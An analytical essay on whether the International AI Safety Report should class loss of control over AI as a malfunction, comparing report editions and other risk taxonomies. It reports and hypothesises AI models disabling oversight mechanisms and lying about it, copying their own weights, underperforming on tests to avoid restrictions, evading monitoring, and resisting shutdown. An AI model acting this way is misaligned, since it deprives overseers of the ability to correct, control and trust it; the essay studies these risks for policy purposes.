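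The same team, led by the same Chair, used all three categories in its full editions. It used only two when writing about safeguards, and none as headings when reporting new evidence on risks. This is easier to explain if the team saw the categories as a way to structure analysis, as the 2026 edition describes them, than if it saw them as the only correct way to divide AI risk.

### How the meaning of loss of control changed

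Loss of control has kept its name and its heading since May 2024, but the writers have described it differently in each edition.

| Edition | Description of loss of control | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, 2024 | Society loses control over general-purpose AI | Researchers debate its likelihood |
| 2025 | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because of its severity |
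| 2026 | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Some consider it implausible, others likely enough to deserve attention because of its potential severity |

In the broadest description, from the highlights of the 2024 interim edition, society might lose control either to a system that resists it or by handing over too many decisions. The 2025 definition focuses on whether anyone still controls the systems. It covers both routes, which the 2025 edition calls active and passive loss of control.

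The second half of the definition changed from "no clear path" to regaining control in 2025 to regaining control being "extremely costly or impossible" in 2026. The 2026 wording concerns how hard it would be to regain control, rather than whether people know how to do it. Suppose the only way to stop a group of AI agents were to shut down a large part of the world's cloud computing for a month. The path would be clear but extremely costly, so this would be loss of control under the 2026 definition and arguably not under the 2025 one. The change may not be deliberate, because Bengio and colleagues use the older wording in the 2026 executive summary and the newer wording in the section on loss of control.

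A footnote in the 2026 edition makes a bigger change by limiting the section on loss of control to the active kind. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which human control weakens because society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. They keep active loss of control under malfunctions but refer readers to the section on human autonomy, under systemic risks, for a partial discussion of scenarios similar to the passive kind.

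This makes the remaining section fit its heading better. In a passive scenario, each system might do exactly what its developers and users want, and the trouble would come from how much people depended on it, so "malfunction" was always an awkward label. In most active scenarios, a system does something its developers did not want.

Active loss of control requires a system with the capabilities and the tendency to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues add that people must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing infrastructure might be able to copy itself to new machines, which a customer service chatbot could not do.

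The explanation for disagreement among experts also changed. The highlights of the interim edition discuss loss of control together with large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. They attribute disagreement about these risks to different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well that will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. The 2026 edition attributes disagreement about loss of control to different views on future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. This explanation still includes people's choices but gives more weight to the behaviour of the systems themselves. Some of the sceptics cited in 2026 doubt that AI will ever have the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

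All three editions treat loss of control as a risk from future systems, with growing detail about current ones. The 2024 edition listed it among the risks that "could emerge" as capabilities advanced. In January 2025, Bengio added a note about OpenAI's o3, because the company had announced the model's early test results after the writers finished the text. He thought the results were relevant to loss of control, among other risks, because o3 did much better than earlier models at programming and abstract reasoning. But there was no information yet on what o3 could do outside tests, and no evidence to confirm or rule out major immediate risks.

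By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had laboratory evidence to report. When researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, some of them disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights. Outside such settings, models still had large gaps in capability. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents lost track of long tasks, although the length of the tasks they could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

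Bengio and colleagues saw these results as early signs of the relevant capabilities. They did not think the evidence, all published before December 2025, was enough to determine whether those capabilities and tendencies would grow into a real risk.

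## The case for calling loss of control a malfunction

No edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a reason for classifying loss of control as a malfunction, so anyone defending the choice has to build the argument from what the writers say elsewhere. The argument works best for active loss of control, the only kind covered in the 2026 edition's section on loss of control.

### Harm that nobody intended

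The simplest argument is that loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report introduces malfunctions as a source of serious risk "even when users have no intention to cause harm". It also divides active loss of control into cases where someone designed or instructed the system to undermine control and cases where nobody did, and notes that researchers have paid most attention to the unintentional cases.

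The International AI Safety Report states both of these points, but the conclusion that loss of control is therefore a malfunction is a reconstruction of its reasoning. Lack of intent is not enough to make a harm a malfunction, since nobody intends mass unemployment either. The harm must also come from what particular systems do, rather than from their adoption across society, as it does when a system hides its actions or resists being shut down.

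The 2025 edition strengthens the argument in its discussion of loss of control, where it describes a misaligned system as one that tends to act against the intentions of both its developers and its users. If such a system escaped control, it would be malfunctioning by either group's standards. By contrast, a chatbot that refuses a request as its developer intended is a doubtful malfunction, because it fails only the user.

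Some people might cause loss of control on purpose, but the International AI Safety Report found limited evidence of how many would want to. The malfunction category already includes some deliberate harm. In the 2026 edition, the section on reliability has a box on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and an AI agent follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker intends the harm, but the agent still fails to do its job. The report also covers such attacks under malicious use.

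### Faults of design and training

A second argument is that loss of control, like ordinary malfunctions, would probably result from a mistake in how people built the system. The report describes two such causes of misalignment, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, although of the two, the 2025 edition presents only misspecification as a main cause.

Goal misspecification can occur when developers cannot directly measure what they want, so they train a model on a substitute. For example, they may want correct answers to difficult questions but reward answers that human evaluators approve of. This teaches the model to answer correctly as long as the evaluators can recognise a correct answer. When they can't, an answer that only looks correct earns the same reward, so the model may learn to be persuasive instead. In one experiment described in the 2026 edition, feedback made AI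 systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

The training process in this example worked as intended. The developers' mistake was to reward approval as though it were correctness. The same kind of mistake could, in principle, contribute to loss of control. Suppose a company rewards an agent for every week in which the company's monitoring software raises no alarm. The company wants the agent to behave safely, but an agent that disabled the software would also get a perfect score.

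In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the training examples do not make the intended goal clear enough. In the video game with the coin, getting the coin and going to its usual place earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's score which of these it had learned. If they had moved the coin around during training, going to the usual place would have stopped working, and training would have rewarded looking for the coin instead.

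To explain how this might lead to loss of control, the 2025 edition uses the example of a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa. The owner means that the dog should never do it, but the dog may learn not to do it while the owner is at home. Similarly, an AI system that could tell when people were watching might learn to behave well only under supervision. The 2025 edition describes this as a form of "deceptive alignment". According to the report, sufficiently capable systems could in theory develop it, though there is little evidence on how likely this is in practice.

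In both cases, people made the mistake before anyone used the system, by rewarding the wrong thing or by choosing examples that were too similar. The developers of a recruitment tool make a comparable mistake if they train it mostly on young applicants' CVs. The report states that misspecification and misgeneralisation can cause misalignment, and that misalignment makes loss of control more likely. It does not state that this is why loss of control counts as a malfunction, but this is easy to infer.

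Loss of control can count as a malfunction even if competent engineers could not have avoided it. The 2026 edition describes alignment as an open scientific problem, but more ordinary malfunctions are also unsolved. Bengio and colleagues found no combination of methods that makes general-purpose AI reliable enough for critical uses, and they still call its false answers malfunctions.

It is unclear whether these faults will become easier to prevent. According to the 2025 edition, human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive outputs, and a wider range of training examples usually reduces generalisation errors. But more capable systems seem more likely to find bad behaviour that their training mistakenly rewards, which is one reason to doubt that loss of control should be classed with ordinary faults.

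### Testing the fit with product failures

The interim edition reproduces an earlier paper's table of the ways AI products fail. It uses the table only in its section on product functionality, so the last column below is a reconstruction.

| Failure mode | What it covers | How well loss of control fits |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Using a system for something beyond its capabilities | Badly, because the system would have to be very capable |
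| Engineering failures | Faulty design, faulty implementation, missing safety features | Well, because a badly chosen reward is a design fault, and a system that nobody can shut down lacks a safety feature |
| Post-deployment failures | Lack of robustness, failure under attack, unanticipated interactions | Well, because misgeneralisation may stay hidden until conditions change |
| Communication failures | Overstated, falsified or misrepresented capabilities | Partly, because people might give a system too much access if they had wrong information about what it could do |

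The interim edition argues that many of these failures happen because people mismeasure or misunderstand a model's abilities and then use it in the wrong setting. This explanation also applies to loss of control. The lawyers who relied on GPT-4's bar exam score overestimated what it could do, but with loss of control, the more dangerous mistake might be to underestimate a system. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A company that believed such a result might give the model access it would otherwise have refused.

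So loss of control fits two of the four failure modes well and a third in part. This supports the placement only modestly, because the failure modes are broad. Almost any accident with a complicated product could count as an "unanticipated interaction". The case is also weaker because loss of control fits worst with impossible tasks, the failure mode that the interim edition discusses at greatest length and illustrates with the lawyers.

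### Agents and shared remedies

The 2026 edition makes a more practical argument when it discusses AI agents, which give people fewer chances to intervene before a mistake does harm. If people lost control of an AI system, they could not intervene at all, or could do so only with enormous difficulty.

We could therefore place these failures on a scale, from a false citation that a lawyer can check before filing, through an agent's mistake that nobody notices in time, to a system that nobody can stop. This scale is a reconstruction, and Bengio and colleagues might not accept it, since they write that severe loss-of-control scenarios are "different from current instances" of unintended behaviour.

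Even if the failures differ in kind, some of the same precautions help with both. For unreliable agents, the 2026 edition suggests testing them in a closed environment, monitoring how they interact with tools and other agents, and collecting information that helps investigators after an incident. For loss of control, it discusses monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and limiting a system's access and permissions.

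Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud servers, but restricts it to a few machines, records every command, and requires an employee to approve any deletion. These measures would help whether the agent was clumsy and tried to delete the wrong database, or was misaligned and tried to copy itself to another server. The company would not need to know in advance which problem it had, so the people responsible for its safeguards might find it useful to read about both in one place.

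Commercial pressure also makes both problems worse. The 2025 edition attributes some reliability failures to the incentive to release products before evaluating them properly. Its section on loss of control warns that intense competition could make companies or countries less likely to do enough work on safety.

However, shared remedies are weak evidence for a shared category. The 2025 edition refers readers interested in reliability to its sections on risk assessment, training and monitoring. It refers readers interested in biological and chemical attacks to the same sections, even though such attacks are not malfunctions.

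Some remedies are also specific to one problem. A developer can reduce false answers by connecting a model to a database of facts, but that would do little to prevent loss of control. Researchers trying to prevent loss of control have to consider that a system might adapt to the remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalise models for evading oversight, the models may learn to evade the monitoring instead.

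### Support from the MIT AI Risk Repository

Some support comes from outside the International AI Safety Report. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing classifications of AI risk into a single database. It covered 43 classifications when it first came out in August 2024. The March 2026 version of the paper sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven groups.

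One of Slattery and colleagues' groups, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", includes both AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals and systems that lack capability or robustness. This comes very close to putting loss of control beside reliability failures. They also note that people may introduce misaligned behaviour during design and development, for instance through goal misgeneralisation, which supports the argument from cause. They put the gradual handover of decisions to AI in another group, on human-computer interaction, much as the 2026 edition moved its partial discussion of similar scenarios to the section on human autonomy.

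But the group may not be very unified. Slattery and colleagues began with an earlier list of six kinds of risk from language models and changed it when they found risks that didn't fit. Safety failures and limitations were among the most common of these, so the seventh group may partly be a collection of risks that didn't fit elsewhere. It also includes the welfare of AI systems, which concerns how people should treat them and isn't a malfunction. Slattery and colleagues also list misaligned systems and failures in the system as separate ways that dangerous capabilities could cause mass harm.

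Slattery and colleagues devised the groups, and a single reviewer usually decided where each risk belonged, so the 74 documents can't be counted as 74 endorsements of the grouping. The team has not formally tested whether other people would sort the risks in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one document with a different scheme, a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that puts loss of control and accidents in separate categories, alongside misuse and systemic risks.

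Stephen Casper was in the writing group for all three editions of the International AI Safety Report and co-authored the repository paper, so the paper's support is not fully independent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was also in the writing group for all three editions, which suggests that the writers had at least some contact with people who preferred a separate category.

The repository also raises a difficulty for the argument from intention. Slattery and colleagues' second classification, based on causes, records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional. They count harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the goal was a person's or an AI system's. An agent that disabled its monitor to reach a goal could therefore count as acting intentionally, unlike a chatbot that gave a false answer. The International AI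 Safety Report's test doesn't lead to this result because it covers only people's intentions.

### A heading without a forecast

The International AI Safety Report may also use "malfunctions" because the term is neutral. The report had to explain loss of control to governments while experts disagreed about whether it could happen at all. The interim edition calls the risk highly contentious, and says that there is no agreed method for assessing its likelihood and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. "Malfunctions" is an engineering term that implies no forecast, so readers can accept it whether they think loss of control is likely or impossible.

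Giving loss of control its own category might have suggested that the writers considered it as important as all malicious use, or as all the effects of AI on society. They may have listed it as a malfunction to avoid that impression, but no published source confirms this.

The 2025 executive summary says that each of the three categories contains some risks that have already materialised and others that might do so in the next few years, which is consistent with this motive. A category containing only loss of control would not have fit this pattern, because it would have held only hypothetical risks. Under malfunctions, loss of control appeared with false answers and bias, both of which had already done documented harm. But the summary describes the finished scheme, and the writers may have noticed the pattern only after choosing the categories.

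Staying neutral is a better reason to avoid giving loss of control too much prominence than to call it a malfunction, since a separate heading would not have stated a probability either. The word "malfunction" may also suggest that the problem can be fixed, because people usually expect engineers to be able to fix malfunctions. But according to the interim edition, experts disagree about whether technical and governance solutions will arrive in time to keep future systems under control.

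### Whether the word makes the risk sound small

The report treats loss of control as a serious risk, even though the word "malfunction" might suggest something minor. The 2025 and 2026 editions both mention human extinction as a possible outcome. The 2025 edition compares this to the way human control over the environment has threatened other species. It also names loss of control among the concerns that led several hundred AI researchers and developers to sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim edition quoted the same statement but noted that it did not explicitly mention loss of control.

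The other categories also contain harms of very different sizes. Malicious use includes both a fake recording that damages one person's reputation and a biological weapon that might kill many people. Few readers would think the weapon unimportant because it shares a heading with the recording. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how they arise, so it has to explain under each heading how severe each risk could be. In ordinary English, too, the word "malfunction" can describe something very serious, such as a failure in a nuclear reactor.

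This reply works for people who read the section on loss of control, but many officials may read only the executive summary. The 2025 summary mentions the "high potential severity" of loss of control, but the 2026 summary's paragraph on it describes no consequences. The possibility of human extinction first comes up in the section itself, on page 76. A minister who read only the 2026 summary would have little except the word "malfunctions" to indicate how serious the risk might be.

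## The case for giving loss of control its own category

Progress in AI should make many false answers rarer, because they usually come from too little capability. It could also make active loss of control more likely, because that would require a great deal of capability. If progress tends to reduce one risk and increase the other, putting both under a single heading may make it harder to see how each is changing.

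The 2025 International AI Safety Report accepts most of this argument's premises. It says the usual loss-of-control scenarios require both a marked increase in AI capabilities and the use of those capabilities to undermine control. It attributes reliability failures to technical shortcomings and to people's misconceptions about what the technology can do, neither of which depends on a system being unusually capable.

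Bengio's note about OpenAI's o3 model is a small example of the problem. He links o3's test results to loss of control, then adds that its capabilities could also help protect against malfunctions. If loss of control is a malfunction, he is saying that the same capabilities are linked to the risk and might protect against it. This is possible, since a capable system could help people supervise other systems, but the passage reads more naturally if "malfunctions" means ordinary failures.

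Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that more intelligent systems could be more reliable but could also pose greater risks of malicious use and loss of control. Their example is the common practice of training a model to satisfy its users. This makes the model less likely to produce toxic language, which is a standard measure of safety. But users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training improves the model's ability to reason, plan and write code.

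### Two trends under one heading

An invented example shows how a single measure of malfunctions could mislead. Suppose a company uses three successive generations of an AI agent, each for 100,000 tasks a year. A false answer costs the company $100 on average, and losing control of the agent would cost the world $10 billion.

| Generation | False answers per year | Cost of false answers | Yearly chance of losing control | Expected cost of losing control | Total expected cost |
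|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | $500,000 | None | $0 | $500,000 |
| Second | 2,000 | $200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Third | 500 | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |

Between the first and third generations, false answers fall by 90% while the total expected cost more than doubles. A manager who counted malfunctions would almost certainly see only the drop in false answers, because even the third generation would probably run for thousands of years before anyone lost control of it. Adding up the expected costs would help, but the total falls by 40% in the second generation before it rises in the third, so a manager who extrapolated from the first two generations would wrongly expect it to keep falling.

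The example assumes that the chance of losing control rises with capability. If that chance stayed at zero, the falling number of false answers would be a good guide. Nobody can say what the chance is for real systems, and experts disagree about whether it is above zero at any level of capability.

A combined measure could also help companies exaggerate their progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", which includes presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. A company that reduced false answers by building a more capable model could truthfully report fewer malfunctions, even if the model had also become harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measuring capability and safety together, and counting safety research as successful only if it improves safety relative to capability.

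### Limits of the argument from capability

Some reliability failures do not become rarer as models become more capable. The lawyers who relied on GPT-4 trusted it because of a high exam score, and a higher score might have led them to check its work even less. A system may also lack information that skill cannot replace. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that saw only the digital records might make a poor decision.

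Very capable systems can also have surprising weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues mention KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than humans. Researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. If people gave AI agents more important work, the harm from errors could grow even as the error rate fell.

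Greater capability also doesn't necessarily make misalignment worse. According to the 2025 edition, people will probably find it harder to give reliable feedback as AI systems take on more complex tasks, but some evidence suggests that AI can help people give feedback faster or more accurately. With better safeguards, a system would also need more capability to undermine control. Capability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for active loss of control, and the second column of risk in the example might rise slowly or not at all.

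The argument also applies to many kinds of malicious use, which should become more dangerous as models improve because a more capable model could be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. The argument is a good reason to separate loss of control from false answers, but it doesn't by itself show that loss of control needs its own category.

### Telling misalignment from error

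Giving loss of control its own category requires a way to distinguish it from malfunctions. Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In both misalignment and mistakes, an AI system causes harm that its developer did not intend. The harm counts as misalignment if the system "knew" that the developer did not intend it, and as a mistake otherwise.

For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. If the agent had that information and overloaded the line anyway to meet a target that its training had rewarded, the overload would count as misalignment under their test.

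"Know" has a broad technical sense here. A harmful output is misaligned if the reason for it is "intrinsic" and the designers would not endorse it. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training process that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers could detect it with a probe, a tool trained to read the model's internal activity. An "extrinsic" reason lies in the system's surroundings. For instance, a chatbot might tell a joke about death because it had no information that the user was at a funeral.

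This test would move some other malfunctions along with loss of control, including some false answers. A chatbot that recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, because it took a sarcastic comment for serious advice, has made a mistake. But one of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment is a system that gives a convincing answer although it "knows" that the answer is wrong. They also classify bias against minority groups in loan decisions as misalignment, so the recruitment tool that marks down older applicants would probably stay in the same category as loss of control, as it did in the International AI Safety Report until 2025.

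The test is also hard to apply. Two chatbots could give the same false answer for different reasons, and an investigator would have to examine their internal activity to find out. If a probe detected nothing, the factor might be absent or the probe might be inadequate. The 2025 edition avoids this difficulty by defining the relevant capabilities through behaviour. It defines deception, for example, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it notes that such terms do not imply human-like cognition. A category that depended on what a system "knows" would require a much more difficult judgement.

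Shah and colleagues use their four areas to choose safeguards, so they can tolerate some uncertainty about where a risk belongs. They say the areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave some risks out. A developer who could not tell whether an agent was mistaken or misaligned could prepare for both. The International AI Safety Report has to put each section in a category, although it also acknowledges that its categories overlap.

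Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked on the 2025 edition, offer a test that does not depend on knowledge. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and non-catastrophic systemic risks. They write that, unlike in an accident, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what the developer or user intended. Their example is a robot that is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals to do so. They count an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as a misalignment risk.

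The 2025 glossary defines a malfunction by what the developer or user *intended*. A system that perfectly follows a bad design or a careless command can still defeat that intention, so misalignment can count as a malfunction. The everyday meaning of the word seems to exclude misalignment, because it doesn't cover a machine that works as designed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test works better for goal misspecification than for goal misgeneralisation. The researchers in the coin experiment rewarded the right thing, so it is hard to say that the agent worked as designed when it ignored the coin. The test may also cover too much. An ordinary program with a bug does exactly what its code specifies, but most people would still call the result an error.

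Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complex technology and the institutions developing it, like the Chernobyl disaster. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control, for example because the system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme or because its goals change over time. But people in an organisation may have chosen the flawed objective, in which case the cause is partly internal to the AI and partly organisational.

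These classifications are alternatives to the report's scheme, not criticisms of it. Hendrycks and colleagues published theirs almost a year before the interim edition. Shah and colleagues cite the interim edition, but as a source for unintentional active loss of control, which they treat as one form of misalignment. Mantas Mazeika, who wrote the 2023 overview with Hendrycks and Woodside, also joined the writing group for the 2025 edition. Membership of the group doesn't show what Mazeika, Narayanan or Kapoor thought of the placement, but all three have co-written schemes that separate uncontrollable or misaligned AI from accidents.

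The classifications also support a category for misalignment more than one for loss of control. Only "rogue AIs" comes close to a loss of control category. Shah and colleagues avoid naming their areas after specific risks such as loss of control, and their misalignment area includes chatbots that flatter users by agreeing with them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention toxic chatbot outputs as an everyday case of misalignment. Putting loss of control in such a category would separate it from false citations but group it with flattery and toxic outputs. Naming the category after the outcome, as the British paper of October 2023 does, would avoid this.

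### Severity and irreversibility

Some people might want a separate category because loss of control could do far more damage than a reliability failure. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of most of their paper for a similar reason. They consider only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and think it relatively implausible that a mistake alone could cause such harm. Organisations that expect attacks build defences against deliberate attackers, and these should also stop accidental damage. In fields such as industrial safety, engineers already take strong precautions against error. A misaligned system could be harder to stop because it might look for ways around the precautions.

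Some mistakes, however, might do more harm than losing control of a system with few resources. Shah and colleagues suggest that an AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. They also worry about military uses, where the stakes are extreme and competition could lead governments to deploy AI despite the risk.

Severity also would not separate a misaligned system from a biological weapon, which the report lists under malicious use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI agents with general intelligence could be catastrophic if misaligned, but that aligned ones would also create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

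One can separate misalignment from accidents without considering it the greater danger. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it separately so that they can examine the claim of catastrophic misalignment closely, and they are not persuaded by it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

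A stronger reason to treat loss of control differently is that it could be permanent. After many reliability failures, people can correct the system and learn from what happened. The 2025 edition mentions databases of AI incidents, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which can help developers avoid repeating past incidents. If the first serious loss of control were permanent, people might have no chance to apply what they learned from it. The edition warns that if progress were extremely rapid and deceptive alignment common, waiting for the risk to become clear might leave too little time to prepare.

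But other harms can be irreversible too. A patient may die after following false medical advice, and nobody can recall a pathogen after it has spread widely. Irreversibility would also be an awkward boundary for a category. Suppose an AI agent resisted shutdown for an hour before engineers stopped it. Under the 2025 definition, this would not be loss of control, because there was a clear way to regain control. The incident would be a malfunction and an important warning about loss of control, but a separate category might place it in a different part of the report from loss of control itself.

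### Different policy tools

The practical reason to separate the two problems is that they need partly different remedies. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, and deploying them in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars. They also recommend "shields", which check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. One AI system for cooling data centres used a shield to stay within safe operating limits.

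For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend better oversight during training, including using AI to help people judge a model's work. In case this fails, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and watching for suspicious behaviour, as a company would with an employee who might be working against it.

These remedies can work against each other. Shah and colleagues would reduce mistakes in large part by making systems more capable. But they also list improved capability, alongside goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, as one of three conditions for deceptive alignment, because a model would need to plan well to hide an unwanted goal. A minister who funded more capable models to reduce "malfunctions" could therefore make one kind less common while helping create the conditions for another.

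The 2025 edition also describes different policy tasks for the two problems. For reliability, it discusses standards for testing products, organisations that can check compliance, and better public understanding of AI's limits. For loss of control, it emphasises preparing for a risk that may never occur, by doing technical safety research and building governments' capacity to evaluate and govern AI.

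If risks were grouped by the policy tools used against them, though, loss of control might belong with malicious use. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and misalignment lie outside the AI model, in measures such as stronger cybersecurity and better protection of critical infrastructure. They would rely on companies' own incentives to prevent many accidents, with safety regulation to fill the gaps. They also oppose limiting access to powerful AI as a general strategy. They write that such limits might help contain a superintelligent system but would concentrate the market and make society less resilient to ordinary risks.

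Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment need not have this effect in principle. Policymakers would have to consider this trade-off between misalignment and misuse whether or not loss of control had its own category.

The International AI Safety Report already covers reliability and loss of control in separate sections, so it can give separate advice on each. In the 2025 edition, each section has its own definitions, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers, and both refer readers to mostly the same sections on managing risk. A policymaker who read both would gain little from a new heading.

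A separate category for loss of control would matter more where the report mentions only the categories and not the risks within them. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that "misuse, malfunctions, and systemic disruption can erode trust and impede adoption". That is reasonable for a malfunction such as false answers, but a severe loss of control would be a much bigger problem than slow adoption.

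## The case that loss of control belongs to all three categories

A diagram in Bengio's 2025 edition separates passive from active loss of control, then splits the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the system to undermine control. The three resulting kinds don't all fit the same category, but listing loss of control under malfunctions or giving it a category of its own treats it as a single kind of risk.

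### Sorting the scenarios

The 2025 edition describes two ways passive loss of control could happen. People might delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise. Or, if nobody requires people to supervise AI systems, they might trust the systems so much that they stop doing it.

Suppose banks across a country let AI systems decide who gets a loan. The systems make fewer bad loans than people did, so the banks stop checking the decisions and lay off their loan officers. Fifteen years later the banks could still switch the systems off, but lending would stop, and so would much of the economy. Nobody has meant harm, and every system has done what its bank wanted. The danger comes from how widely banks have adopted the systems, so under the report's definitions it is a systemic risk.

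Someone could deliberately cause active loss of control. A criminal might tell an AI agent to lock hospitals' files, copy itself to new computers and ignore any later order to stop, including his own. This is malicious use because he intends harm.

People might also set a system loose without wanting to cause harm. The 2025 edition mentions two other motives: the belief that humanity should cede control to superior AI, and the wish to protect a system from outside interference. Suppose the owner of a trading firm builds an agent and fears that rivals will sabotage it. He instructs it to resist all interference, even from him, since a rival might impersonate him. If nobody can stop the agent later, the loss of control isn't malicious use, because the owner intended no harm. It isn't a malfunction under the 2025 glossary either, because the agent is operating as its developer and user intended.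 It isn't systemic, because only one firm uses the agent.

The most familiar scenario is active and unintended. A software company tells an agent to finish a program by Friday. The company's monitoring software slows the agent down, so the agent disables it and moves its work to a server that the staff can't reach.

| Scenario | Kind of loss of control | Does anyone intend harm? | Does the system do what its developer and user intended? | Category under the report's definitions |
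|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that can't lend without AI | Passive | No | Yes | Systemic risk |
| The criminal's agent | Active, intended | Yes | Yes, if he built it himself | Malicious use |
| The trading firm's agent | Active, intended | No | Yes | None, on a strict reading |
| The software company's agent | Active, unintended | No | No | Malfunction |

Only the last scenario is plainly a malfunction. The others fit their categories less neatly than the table suggests. If the criminal used another company's model, the agent would be doing what he intended but not what its developer intended, so the case could count as a malfunction as well as malicious use. And passive loss of control isn't always systemic. A single hospital might lose the staff who could work without its AI system, which would be serious for its patients but not a risk to society as a whole.

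The 2025 edition gives passive loss of control one main paragraph and deliberate loss of control about one more, so the heading "malfunctions" suits most of what the section covers. But the section's coverage follows the amount of research on each scenario, which is a poor guide to how likely each one is. The edition lists passive loss of control among the subjects that have been studied particularly little.

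### What became of passive loss of control

The footnote in the 2026 edition refers readers interested in passive loss of control to the section on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy there as self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Most of their evidence concerns individuals.

Some of the evidence is about automation bias. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked suggestions that an AI system had supposedly made. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

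Other studies suggest that relying on AI may weaken people's skills. Three months after one group of clinicians began using AI to help detect tumours, their ability to detect them without it had fallen by about 6%. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. That result is weaker evidence, because the participants assessed themselves, and people who think less critically may use AI more.

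The section also covers AI companions, some of which have tens of millions of users. Several studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

Part of passive loss of control moved into this section. The 2025 edition used automation bias as evidence that people might stop supervising AI, and the tumour study shows how they might lose the ability to supervise it. Doctors who could no longer find tumours unaided would struggle to notice when an AI system missed one. Near the end of the section, Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect weaker decision-making skills to impair oversight of AI in critical sectors. They add that small losses of autonomy might accumulate across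 economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call both possibilities highly speculative and give them only a few sentences.

The section doesn't discuss decisions that are too fast or complex for anyone to supervise. It mentions that organisations and governments have incentives to adopt AI quickly, but mainly to explain why they might not carefully evaluate its effects on people.

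Autonomy also differs from control. Someone who depends on an AI companion has lost some autonomy, but the developer has lost no control if it can still switch the companion off. In the lending example, the bankers may think independently and have no attachment to any chatbot, yet still be unable to supervise the systems that run their banks. The 2026 edition keeps much of the evidence about passive loss of control but presents it as evidence for a different risk.

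It is odder still that the 2026 edition removed passive loss of control from the section when its new definition of loss of control fits such cases better than the old one. The banks in the example may not have lost control under the 2025 wording, because they still have a switch. But using the switch would be "extremely costly", which is enough under the 2026 wording.

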